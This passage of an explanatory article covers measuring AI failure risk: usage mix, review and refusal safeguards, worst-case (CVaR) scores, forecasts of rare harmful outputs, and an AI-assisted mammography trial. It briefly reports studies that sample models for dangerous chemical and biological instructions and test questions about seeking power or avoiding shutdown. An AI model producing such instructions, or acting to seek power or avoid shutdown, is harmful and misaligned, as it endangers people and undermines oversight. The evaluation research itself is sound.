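The true slope could also be steeper than the measured one, because random errors in the estimated times would flatten it, and so would a model that overlooks its own mistakes on hard tasks. Appel and colleagues checked Claude's ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and say the ratings are reliable only for general direction. They didn't rate the stakes of the requests, so the data can't show whether failures were more common where they could do more harm.

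The mix of requests changes over time. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a follow-up, reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. Requests also became slightly simpler, with the average time a person would need to complete them falling by about two minutes. Evaluators who reweight test results to match actual use should therefore update the weights regularly.

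The failure rate on hard tasks in actual use also depends on who brings them. People who had used Claude for at least six months tended to bring more demanding work, yet their success rate was about five percentage points higher than other users'. The gap was about three points when comparing the same kinds of task. If experienced users bring more of the hard tasks, failure will rise less steeply with difficulty than it would if all users brought the same mix of tasks. A company that has new users bring the hardest tasks to an AI system shouldn't expect them to succeed as often as experienced users do.

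*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users had more failures overall, because they attempted much more complex tasks. But they had fewer invisible failures, in which the user shows no sign of noticing that anything went wrong. An unnoticed failure is more likely to cause harm, so a group with a higher failure rate could still be at lower risk.

How hard the work looks also depends on whether we count requests or projects. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tend to start with their broadest and most complex request and follow it with narrower refinements. If each project consists of one hard request and nine small corrections, 10% of requests are hard, but every project depends on a hard request.

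### Review, refusal and delegation

Safeguards can change the risk without changing the system's test score. The first system in the 900/100 example failed 18 routine cases, with stakes of 1, and 20 critical ones, with stakes of 50. The table compares what happens if reviewers catch 80% of the failures in the cases they check, or if the system declines to answer 30 critical cases. Each declined case counts as a harm of 5, for the delay in finding help elsewhere.

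| Safeguard | Critical failures left | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.018 |
| Reviewers check 100 random cases | 18.4 | 0.937 |
| Reviewers check the 100 critical cases | 4 | 0.218 |
| System declines 30 critical cases at random | 14 | 0.868 |
| System declines 30 critical cases, including 15 it would have failed | 5 | 0.418 |

When reviewers check the critical cases, the loss falls slightly below 0.224, the estimate based on only the average error rate and average stakes. Checking the same number of random cases barely reduces the loss. Review can therefore remove the effect of clustering, but only if reviewers know which cases are critical and catch most of the errors in them.

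Refusal similarly works well only if the system has low confidence on the cases it would fail, but ChatGPT Health's confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. A system like that would decline cases nearly at random, and the drawbacks of its refusals would offset part of the benefit.

People and models both seem to take more care over complex work. MarketNews reproduces results from 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As tasks became more complex, users interrupted the agent more often and the agent stopped more often to ask for clarification, with the agent's stops increasing faster than the interruptions. This suggests that oversight concentrates on harder tasks, as it should, but it doesn't show that oversight catches a larger share of the errors, because complex tasks also give people more to interrupt.

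By contrast, success rates from conversations may understate the risk once the same work moves to agents, because people delegate more to them. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. When the output was a blog post or article, a typical chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A user has many chances to notice an error over 13 rounds, but someone who gives one instruction has to find any errors in the finished work.

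### Averaging over the worst cases

Expected loss treats one loss of 1,000 and a thousand losses of 1 as equally bad. An evaluator who cares more about the single large loss can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average loss over the worst cases, defined as a fixed share of all cases, often 5%.

Suppose one system has a loss of 1 on 50 of 100 cases, another has a loss of 10 on five of them, and both have no loss on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.5, but over each system's five worst cases, the average is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

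The share has to be small enough to separate bad failures from ordinary ones. In the 900/100 example, the worst 5% is 50 cases. The first system fails only 38, so all its losses fall within those 50, and its CVaR is 1,018 / 50, or 20.4. That is exactly 20 times its expected loss, and the ratio would be the same whichever 38 cases the system failed. For any system that fails fewer than 5% of cases, the worst-5% figure therefore adds no information beyond the expected loss. Averaging over the worst 1% is more useful here. It gives 50 for the first system and 10.8 for the second, which fails mainly on routine cases. But the worst 1% of a test with 900 items is only nine items, so the estimate will be unstable.

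Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to 11 models' answers to 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The four scores h combine into one risk score:

**risk = −[ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln(1 − h₄)]**

An answer that scores 0.5 for bias, 0.2 for unfairness and zero for the rest has a risk of −ln(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.92. These are the results for five of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of a model's total risk came from its worst 5% of prompts.

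| Model | Average risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total risk in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

On Abhishek and colleagues' test, average risk was a good guide to which models had the worst tails. Ranking all 11 models by average risk gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their table of results doesn't show this. Models whose averages are within 10% of each other differ by at most 13% in CVaR.

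In the last column, the models with lower average risk had more of that risk concentrated in a few prompts. If this holds more widely, finding and fixing failures on the worst prompts would help a good model more than a poor one, and the average would be less informative about the risk that remains. But the risk scores don't measure real harm, and two of the tested models, including the best one, were also judges. A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer.

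### Forecasting failures too rare to see

CVaR covers only the cases in the test. A system that handles millions of requests may fail in ways that a test with a thousand cases misses, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Measuring these shares requires a very accurate judge, because one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would, on average, flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

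Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny. For the highest ones, each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply −log p by roughly the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. The forecast p for the riskiest query in 100,000 is then 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, although a test that collected one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. In practice,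 Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

One test of the method covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

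Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it may differ from the probability that the model would give useful instructions in any wording. In a smaller test based on sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do as an agent.

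An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable for a release decision, because forecasts of one catastrophic act in a billion requests and one in a thousand lead to different decisions even with that much uncertainty. A greater problem is that Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users change their requests and attackers adapt to the system. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also made no forecasts beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, and the models they tested date from 2024.

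Estimating very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a large number of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose internal activity they have altered to make harmful answers more common. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems.

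### Counting what breast screening missed

Researchers can avoid guessing how well a test matches actual use by following real cases until the errors come to light. This is possible in breast cancer screening because many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with high scores. The trial therefore measured the AI system and its users together, including the effect of reducing human review for mammograms the AI scored as low-risk.

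| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The last three rows overlap, since a cancer can be invasive, large and aggressive at once. They show no sign that the higher detection rate came from finding more slow-growing cancers while missing more dangerous ones. Interval cancers fell by 12% overall and by 27% among the more aggressive types.

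Neither fall is firmly established. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A gap as large as the one between 43 and 59 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that screening with AI was not worse.

The counts can't show whether the misses cluster on dangerous cancers. More than half of the interval cancers in the AI group were of aggressive types, but fast-growing cancers are more likely to cause symptoms before the next screening. A slow-growing cancer that the radiologists missed may stay hidden until then. Some interval cancers were also too small to see, or not yet there, at the original appointment. Testing for clustering would require following the women through later screenings and having radiologists re-read the old mammograms. Even then, there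 were only 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women, so there would be few cases of each type to compare.
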